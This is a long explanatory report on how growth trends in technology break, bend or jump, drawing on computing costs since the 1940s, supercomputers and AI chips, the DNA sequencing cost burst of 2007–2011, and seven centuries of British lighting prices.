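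Short samples make the standard thresholds too lenient, because statisticians derive them for very long series. In Hansen's 2012 lecture notes, a search of quarterly American output data from 1960 to 2011 finds a break with a p-value of 0.008, meaning that a series without a break should give a result this strong less than 1% of the time. When Hansen simulated series without breaks, they gave such a result 10.6% of the time, so the break was not significant. The output series had about 200 observations, though the test also allowed seven coefficients to change. For a technology with 20 observations, it is sensible to simulate the test before trusting its result, as Epoch AI did for AI capabilities.

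The most recent data are also the most likely to change. Van Norden repeated the tests for Canada using the figures available in each quarter, and most of the apparent breaks later disappeared. Strong evidence for one in 1999 vanished when the national accounts were revised in May 2002. American estimates were no steadier. In September 2006, one model gave a probability of well under 10% that productivity had been in a slow-growth phase in the first quarter of that year. By December 2008 the probability for that quarter had risen to over 95%, and 15 months later it was below 60%.

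Many technology series contain only records, such as the fastest aeroplane or the largest model so far. A record can't fall, so the series consists of flat stretches and steps that each look a bit like a jump. A lucky result stays in the series until somebody beats it, whereas it would fade in a series of averages. The flat stretch afterwards can look like a slowdown, and the catch-up like an acceleration. Records also come faster when more people try, even if the typical attempt improves no faster. Plotting every attempt helps where the data exist. A bend can also look like a jump if it falls between two distant measurements.

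A growth rate can also rise gradually, without any break. Farmer and Lafond point to long-term studies of computing that found faster-than-exponential improvement, which curves upwards on a logarithmic chart. A test for breaks will often give a significant result for such a curve, because two straight lines fit it better than one.

Detecting this kind of growth directly is also difficult. In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) tested a detector on simulated series. As noise rose from low to high, the false alarm rate and the share of real accelerations missed both rose from 5% to 15%. Orban has not yet applied the detector to real data. The definition is also too loose, because it requires only a positive third derivative of performance, which ordinary exponential growth also has.

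Adding data is a better check. Suppose a growth rate rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.3 a year over 20 years. The best-fitting pair of lines has slopes of 0.15 and 0.25, and they meet in year 10 without a gap, as they would for a real bend. If the same gradual rise continues for another ten years, the best-fitting break moves to year 15, whereas a real break would have stayed in year 10.

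## When has computing become cheaper faster, and when has it slowed?

The cost of a calculation barely fell before the 1940s and has fallen very quickly since, though at an uneven pace. The size and timing of the changes in pace depend on the measure. In several periods, the trend in machine speed changed while the trend in computation per dollar did not, or the reverse.

### From clerks to personal computers

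The longest series comes from the economist William Nordhaus, whose *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) gathers prices and speeds for 253 ways of calculating, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. One unit of computing power is roughly that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. The cost of a calculation includes the yearly cost of owning and running the machine, adjusted for inflation.

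No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several together. The early machines' scores depend mostly on how fast they add. For computers built between the Second World War and about 1975, the scores come from a formula that also includes memory, word length and the time spent on input and output. Scores for later machines come from standard test programs. Errors could build up across the linked tests, so Nordhaus had a colleague time a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion according to the linked index.

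The early data are much weaker. Nordhaus found reasonably reliable figures on both price and performance for only 12 devices from before 1940, and estimates of early machines' performance differ by as much as a factor of three.

Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion, nearly all of it after 1945. Converted to doublings, Nordhaus's estimates for each period are:

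| Period | Growth in computation per dollar (doublings a year) | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.01 | more than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 0.65 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 0.61 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 0.52 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 0.31 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 1.07 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 0.88 | 1.1 years |

The rate of progress before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Comparing typical machines from different periods gives somewhat faster early progress, at a few percent a year. Either way, the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as good as a skilled clerk. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan in four out of five contests.

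Two changes in the table, the accelerations of 1945 and 1985, are clearly significant. The 1945 change is almost seven standard errors from zero, so it hardly matters that Nordhaus already knew roughly when it happened. A search for the best-fitting date gives 1944, but neighbouring years fit about as well.

### The break of the 1940s

The break falls around the Second World War because engineers then replaced moving parts with electrical ones. Relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets, appear in Nordhaus's data from 1939, and vacuum tubes, which have no moving parts, from 1942. The idea of storing a program in the machine's memory also dates from the 1940s. A single replacement might have produced only a one-time jump, but transistors replaced tubes from the mid-1950s, microprocessors followed in 1971, and engineers kept improving each kind of component while it was in use.

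Nordhaus's regression can't show whether there was also a jump, because it joins the straight lines for successive periods end to end. It allows the slope to change but leaves no room for a gap. His figures for the median machine of each period are more helpful. Between 1900–1939 and the 1940s:

- computation per dollar rose 3.6-fold, which would take about 3 years at the rate of growth between the 1940s and the 1950s
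- computing power rose 94-fold, which would take about 10 years at its own later rate
- the number of basic machine cycles per second rose 33,000-fold, which would take about 48 years

If the faster growth began in 1944 or 1945, there were only five or six years left in the decade. That is enough to explain the gain in computation per dollar with a bend alone. It is too short for the gain in computing power, which probably jumped as well as bent, and far too short for the gain in cycle speed. The first electronic machines were enormously faster than calculators, but they were also so expensive that their buyers at first got little more computation for their money. (The medians cover few machines, and a 3.6-fold gain is not much larger than the uncertainty in the early data.)

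Speed and cost diverged again from the 1970s to the 1980s. The median machine's computing power grew by only 0.11 doublings a year, down from 0.36 over the previous decade, while computation per dollar grew by 0.42, almost the same as the earlier 0.45. The likely reason is that small personal computers had entered the sample, since the median machine of the 1980s also had half as much memory as the median machine of the 1970s. Personal computers were far cheaper than many older machines but no faster. However, Nordhaus found in his regression that costs fell more slowly between 1975 and 1985, which he could not explain.

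### Has the growth rate kept rising?

The table is also consistent with a growth rate that has been rising all along, with some noise. Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee's 2006 paper, *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, contains suitable data for testing this. It tracks how much information people could store in a given volume, how fast they could send it and how fast they could calculate, as well as each of these per dollar. Most of the six series start in the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to each on a logarithmic scale, which assumes a constant growth rate.

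Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested that assumption on the same data. They kept only the record-setting technologies and allowed for runs of good and bad years. One of their curves was a hyperbola, for which the doubling time D shrinks by a fixed amount s every year:

D(t) = D₀ − st

If the doubling time was 10 years in 1900 and shrank by 0.08 years every year, it would be 2 years in 2000 and zero in 2025, when performance would become infinite. That is physically impossible, so growth on such a curve has to slow down at some point. If the doubling time did not shrink at all, the growth rate would be constant.

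In all six series, the doubling time had shrunk by a statistically significant amount, but Nagy and colleagues could not determine the shape of the acceleration. Besides the hyperbola, they tried a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, and two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which is the equation for a bend. On the Bayesian information criterion, the two lines scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four. The margins were too small to be decisive. Nagy and colleagues did not regard the breakpoints as technological revolutions, and they expected the two lines to forecast badly, because a trend that has broken once may well break again.

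None of the curves used by Nagy and colleagues allows for a jump, so a jump in the 1940s could explain some of the apparent acceleration in calculating speed. Nordhaus's growth rates also fell for three decades after 1955, which does not fit a steady acceleration. There is therefore strong evidence that progress in computing accelerated over the long run, but only weak evidence that the acceleration was smooth and continuing. Growth in one important measure had already slowed sharply by the time Nagy and colleagues published.

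### The end of Dennard scaling

For decades, making transistors smaller also made them faster without making chips hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who worked out the rules for it in the 1970s. The power that a transistor uses when switching follows a formula that Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, gives as

power = frequency × C × V²

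where C is capacitance, a measure of how much charge the transistor has to move, and V is voltage. Suppose that engineers make every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller. Capacitance then falls by a factor of 1.4, the voltage can fall by the same factor, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power changes by 1.4 × (1/1.4) × (1/1.4)², which is about a half. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so the chip uses as much power as before but has twice the transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast.

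This depends on lowering the voltage. At low voltages, very small transistors leak current when they are switched off, and that leakage heats the chip. If the voltage stays the same and the frequency rises, each transistor's power use no longer falls, so a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice the power. With no increase in frequency, it would still use 1.4 times as much.

The Next Platform (2019), a trade publication on high-end computing, dates the breakdown to 2005–2007. Clock rates had risen from 3 million cycles per second to about 4 billion over roughly four decades, then stalled. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes the stall mainly to the power that faster clocks would need.

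The speed of a single processor improved at an increasing rate until about 2002. John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook chapter *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* gives about 25% a year for the first 25 years of electronic computers and about 35% once microprocessors arrived in the late 1970s. From 1986 to about 2002, the rate was about 50% a year. Bill Dally of Nvidia had expected 19% a year after that, but according to *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), his later estimate was closer to 5%. Slowing from 50% to 5% a year lengthens the time it takes speed to double from 1.7 years to 14.

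Heat was only one cause. Processors had also become faster by working on many instructions at once, which requires guessing which way a program will branch. A processor with 15 branches in progress has to guess each correctly 99.3% of the time to get all 15 right 90% of the time. Few programs are that predictable, so processors wasted a growing share of the extra work.

Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. This helps only with work that can be divided. If 1% of a program has to run on one core, 64 cores speed it up by a factor of 1/(0.01 + 0.99/64), or about 39. The slowdown of the 2000s was as severe as the figures for a single processor suggest for programs that cannot be divided, but it may have been hardly noticeable for programs that divide easily.

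### Supercomputers

Scientific computing is mostly work of the second kind. The TOP500 list has tracked its progress since 1993 by ranking supercomputers twice a year on how fast they solve a large system of linear equations. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015), written by the list's editors, reports that the performance of the slowest system on the list grew 1.91-fold a year until 2008 and 1.55-fold a year afterwards. Over 11 years, the earlier rate multiplies performance by about 1,000 and the later rate by about 100.

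To find the cause, they separated the performance of each chip (strictly, each processor socket) from the number of chips in a machine, using new systems without special accelerators:

| Component | Growth per year before 2008 | Growth per year after 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | 1.45× | 1.45× |
| Chips per system | 1.29× | 1.07× |
| Both together | 1.87× | 1.55× |

The performance of each core had stagnated, but chips kept improving at the same rate because they had more and more cores. Growth in supercomputer performance still slowed in those years, because buyers were no longer adding chips as quickly.

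In 2019 Strohmaier instead blamed the end of Dennard scaling, The Next Platform reported. Commercial buyers, who own most of the machines near the bottom of the list, saw smaller gains for their money and bought smaller systems or none. Government laboratories saved up for longer and bought bigger machines, which would explain why the combined performance of all 500 systems did not slow until 2013. The financial crisis is a less likely cause, since the slowdown outlasted it by many years.

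The two accounts may be compatible, but if performance per chip kept growing 1.45-fold a year, buyers must have been disappointed by something else, such as the price of the chips, their electricity use or how poorly everyday software ran on many cores. The figures above don't measure any of these.

Growth at the bottom of the list has slowed much further since. The slowest system's performance rose only 12% a year, from 1.51 petaflops (million billion operations per second) in June 2021 (TOP500, 2021) to 2.66 in June 2026 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026). Over the same period, the combined performance of the list rose 46% a year, from 2.79 to 18.74 exaflops (1,000 petaflops each). Buyers are also replacing far fewer machines. About 190 of the 500 systems used to be new on each list, but TOP500 (2026) counted 27 in November 2026.

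Some of the slowdown in the TOP500 may be due to missing machines, since owners have to submit their results. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* points out that many large machines, including clusters at China's national laboratories, are not on the list. While growth slowed for single processors and the TOP500, growth in training compute per AI model sped up, mostly because AI developers used more chips for longer.

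### Did chip prices stop falling?

Economists have also disagreed about whether chip prices began to fall more slowly in the 2000s. In the official American price index, microprocessor prices fell very quickly in the late 1990s but much more slowly from the mid-2000s. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that the index had become misleading, because it tracked the price of each chip model over time and Intel had changed how it set prices.

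Suppose a chip costs $200 and its maker releases one twice as fast at the same price. If the maker cuts the old chip to $100, the index records a 50% price fall. If it keeps the old chip at $200 until it stops selling it, the index records no change, although in both cases a buyer can get twice the speed for the same money. Intel had moved from cutting the prices of old chips towards leaving them unchanged. This change in pricing could therefore make the index fall more slowly even if the technology kept improving at the same rate.

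Kenneth Flamm, another economist, thought much of the slowdown was real, because the cost of making a transistor was also falling more slowly. Both sides can be partly right, since an index may exaggerate a real slowdown.

Even before this, how fast computer prices appeared to fall depended heavily on how they were measured. At the rates Nordhaus reports, the official price of computers and related equipment halved every 3.9 years between 1990 and 2004, while his own measure of the cost of computation halved every 1.2 years between 1990 and 2002. Official statisticians priced a computer by its components, whereas Nordhaus priced the tasks it could do. Buyers were also paying for more than calculation. In late 2005, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 processor, and the price of the rest was probably falling more slowly.

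### AI chips

The performance per dollar of the main AI chips grew by 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. It divides the total computing performance of the chips sold each quarter by the inflation-adjusted spending on them, so chips that sell more count for more. The figures use the makers' specified speeds, which real programs seldom reach, and estimated prices, since most of these chips have no list price.

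Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. Most of this acceleration came from one generation of chips replacing another. In early 2025, Nvidia's GB200, part of its Blackwell generation, offered nearly 1.8 times as much performance per dollar as the older H100 and H200. Blackwell's share of spending rose from a fifth at the end of 2024 to nearly four-fifths a year later. Each buyer gets a one-time jump by switching to a new generation, but the average rises gradually because buyers switch at different times. Performance per dollar can't keep doubling every year unless another generation brings a similar improvement soon.

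A longer comparison shows no sign of a change in the growth rate. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was at launch in 2016, which also works out to about 49% a year. However, this compares only two chips, and Epoch AI used a lower rate of 35% in its breakdown of training costs.

Growth of 49% a year is 0.58 doublings a year, close to Nordhaus's figures for 1945 to 1975 and well below those for 1985 to 2006. The measures differ too much for a precise comparison, but AI chips do not seem to be getting cheaper unusually fast compared with computing since the Second World War.

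## Was the fall in DNA sequencing costs a jump or a bend?

Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million to under $8,000. Before 2007, it had been falling about as fast as the cost of computing, and since 2011 it has fallen more slowly than the cost of computing. The fast fall was therefore a temporary burst, though for several years it was easy to mistake for a lasting bend in the trend.

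Sequencing a genome means working out the order of the chemical units, called bases, in an organism's DNA. A human genome has about 3 billion bases. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that the first human sequence, finished in 2003, cost between $500 million and $1 billion. It also collected cost reports every few months from 2001 to 2022 from the sequencing centres it funded.

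### What the series counts

The centres reported what they spent to produce a megabase, a million bases of raw sequence. According to NHGRI, this includes labour, chemicals, overheads and machines, with the price of each machine spread over three years. It leaves out quality control, the development of new methods and most of the later computing, such as assembling and interpreting the sequence. The figures are not adjusted for inflation (Our World in Data, *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, 2023). Adjusting for inflation of 2% or 3% a year would change the growth rates below by only about 0.04 doublings a year.

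For much of this period, the centres sequenced few whole human genomes. They worked on chickens, chimpanzees, honeybees and sea urchins, and later on tumours. Kris Wetterstrand and Jonathan LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, describe how NHGRI converted the reports into the cost of a hypothetical human genome:

cost per genome = 3,000 megabases × coverage × cost per megabase

Coverage is the average number of times the machines read each base. Short stretches of sequence are harder to fit together than long ones, so they need more coverage. NHGRI assumed 6-fold coverage for the older method, Sanger sequencing, and 30-fold for most of the "next-generation" machines that replaced it.

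The figures are for Sanger sequencing through October 2007 and for next-generation machines from January 2008. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost per megabase fell from $397 to $15, a factor of 26. The cost per genome fell by only a factor of five, because the assumed coverage rose from 6-fold to 30-fold. The cost per genome is the better measure of progress, since a megabase read in short pieces is less useful than one read in long pieces.

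The switch was probably less abrupt in the laboratories than it looks on the chart. The company 454 Life Sciences launched the first next-generation machine in 2005, according to *Will long-read sequencing technologies replace short-read sequencing technologies*. NHGRI often collected data on new machines before the centres used them for routine work.

### From 96 channels to millions of spots

In Sanger sequencing, a chemical reaction copies a fragment of DNA many times and stops each copy at a random base, which carries a coloured dye. An electric field then pulls the copies through a very thin tube, shortest first, and a detector reads each copy's colour as it passes. Each tube handled one fragment at a time, and a typical machine had 96 tubes.

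Next-generation machines instead fix millions of fragments to one flat surface, each in its own spot. In Illumina's version, which came to dominate the market, the machine adds one dyed base to every fragment, photographs the surface to record that base at each spot, and repeats the cycle. The stretches of sequence this produces, called reads, are 75 to 150 bases long, compared with 500 to 600 for Sanger sequencing. But according to *Next Generation Sequencing*, the machines produce millions of reads in parallel instead of 96.

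The switch to new machines happened only once, so by itself it would have caused a jump. Costs kept falling quickly for several years because the new design left a lot of room for improvement. Engineers could pack the spots more closely, enlarge the surface and run more cycles, and each change spread the cost of a run over more bases.

The bend in sequencing came almost entirely from better machines, not higher spending. According to the yearly budgets that Wetterstrand and LoTempio list, the centres' combined funding fell from about $122 million in 2007 to $110 million in 2011. Their quarterly output rose about 3,500-fold over the same period. By contrast, the bend in AI training compute came mostly from buying more chips and running them for longer.

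### Three rates of decline

| Date | Cost per genome | Doublings a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,000 | – |
| July 2004 | $19,934,000 | 0.80 |
| October 2007 | $7,148,000 | 0.46 |
| October 2008 | $343,000 | 4.38 |
| October 2009 | $70,300 | 2.28 |
| October 2010 | $29,100 | 1.27 |
| October 2011 | $7,740 | 1.91 |
| April 2015 | $4,210 | 0.25 |
| July 2015 | $1,360 | 6.5 (for one quarter) |
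| May 2022 | $525 | 0.20 |

A doubling here means twice as much sequence per dollar. The last cost comes from DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* and is consistent with the reported cost of about 0.6 cents per megabase. It is less reliable than the others because the centres had almost stopped working for NHGRI by then. They produced enough sequence for about 23 human genomes in each of the last two quarters, compared with about 18,000 in a single quarter in late 2019.

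The table below groups these figures into three periods and compares them with Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years:

| Period | Doublings a year | Time for the cost to halve | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | 0.61 | 20 months | 35% |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | 2.46 | 5 months | 82% |
| October 2011 – May 2022 | 0.37 | 33 months | 22% |
| Moore's law | 0.50 | 24 months | 29% |

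Sequencing improved slightly faster than Moore's law at first, then about five times as fast, then more slowly. More than half of the doublings in almost 21 years came in four of those years.

### Why it was a burst

In 2011, the chart seemed to show a bend. For example, *Sequencing the Connectome*, a 2012 paper on mapping the connections between brain cells by sequencing, reports a thousandfold fall in cost between January 2008 and July 2011 and calls this a 15-fold improvement every year. (The yearly factor was about seven, because those dates are three and a half years apart, not two and a half as the paper has it.) The paper acknowledges that such a rate could not last forever, but says another factor of 100 or more "over the next few years" would not be surprising. The cost per megabase fell about 20-fold over the next eleven years. Had the rate of 2007–2011 continued, a genome would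 have cost about a hundredth of a cent by May 2022.

In the full series, the fast phase looks more like a jump, since it was short and left the cost far below the old trend. For four years, the growth rate was 1.85 doublings a year above its old value, which put sequencing 7.4 doublings ahead of the old trend, or 12 years of progress at the old rate. After a true jump, that lead would have stayed at 12 years. But growth was slower after 2011 than before 2007, so the lead had shrunk to about 8 years by 2022.

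These leads depend heavily on the choice of prior rate. Sanger sequencing was already improving more slowly after mid-2004, at 0.46 doublings a year. Measured against that rate, the lead was about 18 years in 2011 and 16 in 2022. Part of the faster fall before 2004 may also be an accounting effect, because the centres' early reports included some development costs that later ones left out.

There may have been a small jump at the start of the burst. The cost fell 21-fold in the first year, more than in the next two years combined. After subtracting a year of normal progress, that is a gain of about 6 years at the 2001–2007 rate, less than the ten years that AI Impacts counts as substantial. Most of the lead over the earlier trend came from the faster progress that followed.

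### The plateau of the 2010s

The cost fell unevenly after 2011, with long flat stretches. A genome cost $5,900 in April 2012 and still cost $5,700 in October 2014. Then, between April and July 2015, the cost fell by a factor of three. Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute this to Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, which used much the same chemistry as before but ran many instruments in parallel. The fall equalled 6.5 years of progress at the average rate since 2011, and the cost then stayed roughly flat until late 2018, which makes this a much clearer jump than the one in 2008.

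The plateau may have occurred because the technology had matured. Muir, Li and colleagues argue in *The real cost of sequencing* (2016) that long exponential trends are often made up of S-shaped curves, one for each technology. Costs fall slowly while engineers develop a technology, quickly once production improves, and slowly again as the technology nears its limits. Sanger sequencing in its last years and next-generation sequencing after 2011 both fit this pattern.

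Lack of competition may also have kept sequencing costs high. In its 2019 complaint *In the Matter of Illumina, Incorporated*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Illumina had held over 80% of the American market for next-generation sequencing systems since at least 2013 and over 90% since 2015. It also alleged that Illumina had raised prices profitably without driving customers away, and that its patents kept out rivals such as the Chinese company BGI. NHGRI's figures include what laboratories pay for machines and chemicals, so a supplier with this much market power could keep the figures high even if its own costs were falling.

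The FTC was trying to stop Illumina from buying a smaller rival, PacBio. According to the complaint, Illumina considered cutting prices in response to PacBio's improving machines, but decided to buy the company instead. The two companies told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority that PacBio's machines produce much longer reads, so they were not competitors (*Anticipated acquisition by Illumina, Inc. of Pacific Biosciences of California, Inc*, 2019). They abandoned the deal in January 2020.

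Customers complained about prices too. *An Orthogonal Approach to Genome Sequencing* (Hernandez, 2018) quotes a Mayo Clinic physician who said that Illumina "charges a fortune for reagents", the chemicals its machines use up. At that time, BGI was already offering to sequence a complete genome for $600.

Maturity explains the end of the burst better than market power does, because the timing does not fit market power well. The FTC dated Illumina's monopoly to 2009 at the latest, when costs were still falling several-fold a year, and the steepest fall of the following decade came in 2015, when Illumina had over 90% of the American market. Weak competition may explain why costs stood still for years at a time after the burst instead of returning to their old rate of decline.

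The costs that NHGRI leaves out cannot have caused the plateau in its figures, but they make the plateau in total costs more pronounced. If the omitted analysis and storage had cost a constant $500 per genome, the total would still have fallen about 870-fold between 2007 and 2011, compared with 920-fold in NHGRI's series. Between 2011 and 2022, it would have fallen only 8-fold instead of 15-fold.

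### Prices in 2026

Competition has since returned. Illumina's 2022 machine could sequence more than 20,000 genomes a year, compared with about 7,500 for its predecessor (Axios, *There's a new competition for faster, cheaper DNA sequencing*, 2022). *Séquençage de l'ADN* (2025) describes a cheaper method from Roche as the end of a near-monopoly. By September 2026, CNAG, a genomics centre in Barcelona, had a Roche machine that can analyse a human genome in four hours (CNAG, 2026).

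The lowest advertised price is $60 per genome, which Ultima Genomics (2026) announced in October. Its machines sequence DNA on large silicon wafers. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center, which runs one of them, describes the $60 as the cost of raw sequencing reagents at 30-fold coverage. Ultima Genomics bases the price on the list price of four wafers, each producing 18 to 20 billion reads.

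The Minnesota centre charges $3,204 to $4,038 for a wafer with 10 to 12 billion reads. In a 2025 project with about 900 people, it put 24 samples on each wafer, or $134 to $168 per genome at these rates. Preparing the DNA costs extra, and University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Ultima Short Read Sequencing* lists this at $70 per sample. PacBio planned to offer long-read genomes to large customers in 2026 for less than $300 each, and Human Longevity (2026) sells a clinical-grade genome to the public for $599.

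| What the buyer gets | Price per genome |
|---|---|
| Ultima reagents only | $60 |
| Sequencing at Minnesota, 24 samples per wafer | $134–168 |
| The same, with sample preparation at Wisconsin's price | $204–238 |
| PacBio long-read genome, large customers | under $300 |
| Human Longevity clinical-grade genome | $599 |

Reagent prices and full costs also differed during the burst. *Next Generation Sequencing* gives a reagent price of about $10,000 for a genome on Illumina's newest machine in 2010, when NHGRI's centres were reporting full costs of around $30,000.

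Much of the difference depends on how many genomes a laboratory sequences. Ultima's largest machine costs at least $1.25 million, according to BriefGlance's *Ultima Genomics Doubles Sequencing Output with UG200 Series Launch*, and can sequence 60,000 genomes a year. If its price is spread over three years, the period NHGRI uses, the machine adds $7 per genome at full capacity and $139 per genome in a laboratory that sequences 3,000 a year.

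Cheap genomes may also be less complete. Illumina (2025) objected that Ultima Genomics had measured the accuracy of its earlier machine, the UG 100, on a benchmark that left out 4.2% of the genome. However, Illumina competes with Ultima and has an interest in the result, and Ultima reports much better coverage of medically important regions with its 2026 machines.

University prices are a closer match than Ultima's $60 to NHGRI's 2022 figure of $525, which includes labour, machines and overheads. At $204 to $238 per genome, they imply that sequencing has improved by only 0.25 to 0.3 doublings a year since 2022, slightly below the average for 2011–2022. Using Ultima's price instead would give 0.7 doublings a year, faster than before 2007. University charges are a rough guide to costs, since they may include subsidies, but there is no sign of a second burst in them so far.

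Sequencing prices could fall soon. Ultima's newest wafers produce nearly twice as many reads as the ones Minnesota sells. If the charge per wafer stayed the same, sequencing would cost about $70 to $85 per genome, and preparing the sample would cost almost as much as sequencing it.

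## How did new energy technologies change the price of light?

The price of artificial light in Britain hardly changed between 1300 and 1750, then fell about 8,000-fold by 2000. This fall has lasted more than two centuries, through candles, gas, kerosene and electricity, whereas the fast fall in sequencing costs ended after four years. The record of light prices is the longest well-measured price series for a technical service and one of the clearest examples of a lasting change in growth rate.

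### The price of a lumen-hour

A lumen is a unit of light output that weights each colour by how sensitive the human eye is to it. A wax candle emits about 13 lumens and a traditional 100-watt bulb about 1,600. A lumen-hour is the light that a one-lumen source gives in an hour. The bulb would take 26 days to give a million lumen-hours, and the candle almost nine years.

People buy candles, gas or electricity, not lumen-hours, so historians have to calculate the price of light:

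price of light = price of energy / efficiency of the lamp

*Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2005) estimates the price of lighting energy in Britain and how much light it produced. In 1800, lighting fuel was mostly tallow, the animal fat in cheap candles. It cost about 25 pence per kilowatt-hour, in 2000 prices, and each kilowatt-hour gave 36 lumen-hours. In 2000, a kilowatt-hour of electricity cost about 4 pence and gave 25,000 lumen-hours. Energy had become about six times cheaper, but light about 4,000 times cheaper.

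### From wood fires to fluorescent bulbs

William Nordhaus, whose series on computing costs appears above, had already studied light in 1996. He measured the oldest light sources himself, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. He burned nine kilograms of wood in front of a light meter, which lasted three hours. A Roman lamp holding an eggcup of sesame oil burned all day, and more brightly than the wood.

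Human Progress's *Lighting costs near nothing now* lists some of Nordhaus's results:

| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Open wood fire | 0.002 |
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti (whale-wax) candle | 0.10 |
| Early town-gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

Lighting efficiency improved by 0.04% a year between the oil lamps of Babylon and the candles of the early nineteenth century, according to Nordhaus, quoted by AIER, an American economic research institute. Between 1800 and 1992, it improved 900-fold, or about 3.5% a year. Its doubling time fell from about 1,700 years to 20.

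Nordhaus also calculated how long people had to work for 1,000 lumen-hours of light, which a modern bulb gives in just under an hour. Gathering enough firewood took 58 hours. A worker in 1800 needed 5.4 hours, one in 1900 needed 13 minutes, and one in 1992 needed less than half a second. The work time fell faster than the inflation-adjusted price because wages rose faster than other prices.

A conventional price index misses most of this because it tracks the prices of candles and electricity, not the price of the light they produce. *The Trouble with GDP* (2017) reports that between 1800 and 1992 the price of light rose three- to fivefold by the conventional method but fell more than a hundredfold per lumen-hour. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus concluded that conventional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600.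 The lower figure matches the 900-fold gain in efficiency, which such an index leaves out.

### Seven centuries of British prices

Fouquet and Pearson's series begins in 1300. Nordhaus's list contains individual devices, some of them the best of their time, whereas this series averages over whatever people were using. In the last column, a doubling means twice as much light per pound:

| Year | Price of lighting energy (pence per kWh) | Efficiency (lumen-hours per kWh) | Price of light (£ per million lumen-hours) | Doublings a year since the previous row |
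|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 38 | 19 | 19,875 | – |
| 1500 | 26 | 22 | 11,140 | 0.004 |
| 1700 | 38 | 27 | 13,050 | −0.001 |
| 1750 | 40 | 29 | 13,690 | −0.001 |
| 1800 | 25 | 36 | 6,630 | 0.021 |
| 1850 | 20 | 190 | 1,175 | 0.050 |
| 1900 | 6 | 500 | 276 | 0.042 |
| 1950 | 10 | 11,600 | 10 | 0.096 |
| 2000 | 4 | 25,000 | 1.70 | 0.051 |

From 1300 to 1750, the price of light fell at an average rate of 0.0012 halvings a year, or one halving in more than 800 years. From 1800 to 2000, the average rate was 0.06 halvings a year, or one every 17 years. This was about 50 times the earlier rate, but still slow compared with computing.

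Measuring the change in years of prior progress is almost useless here because the old rate was so close to zero. The gain since 1800 equals about 10,000 years of progress at the average rate for 1300–1750. At the 1500–1750 rate, the measure is undefined because light was getting more expensive.

The date of the bend is uncertain. The price of light halved between 1750 and 1800, before gas lighting, mainly because tallow became cheaper. Some of that fall only reversed an earlier rise. Early in the century the government had taxed candles, which added about 10% to the price of light, and by the mid-1740s the price was nearly 50% higher than in 1700.

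The growth rates for each half-century are also uncertain. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson 2012) revised the price for 1850 to £2,600, more than double their earlier figure. With the revised figures, growth falls from 0.05 to 0.03 doublings a year in the first half of the nineteenth century and rises from 0.04 to 0.07 in the second half. The average for 1800–2000 hardly changes. The revised growth rate increases in every half-century from 1750 to 1950, which looks more like a gradual acceleration than a sudden change in 1800.

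Prices for the early centuries often come from one or a few institutions in southern England, and Fouquet and Pearson advise readers to trust only the broad trends. Fouquet's latest update adjusts for inflation differently and starts at a far higher price. Our World in Data's *The price of lighting has dropped over 99.9% since 1700* shows the updated price falling from about £34,000 in the early 1300s to between £10,000 and £15,000 in the 1700s and £2.15 in 2023. Even on these figures, the price took more than two centuries to halve before the Industrial Revolution.

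### Did gas, kerosene and electricity cause jumps?

The history of each fuel makes a large jump in price unlikely, although prices 50 years apart could hide one. Town gas, made from coal, gave twice as much light per unit of energy as tallow when it arrived in the early 1800s, but it also cost more, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*. By 1850, gas was half the price of tallow, and gas lamps had improved a great deal. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* puts their efficiency at 68 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour in 1800 and 880 in 1950. Gas also needed pipes, which many households could not afford until coin-operated meters arrived in the 1890s.

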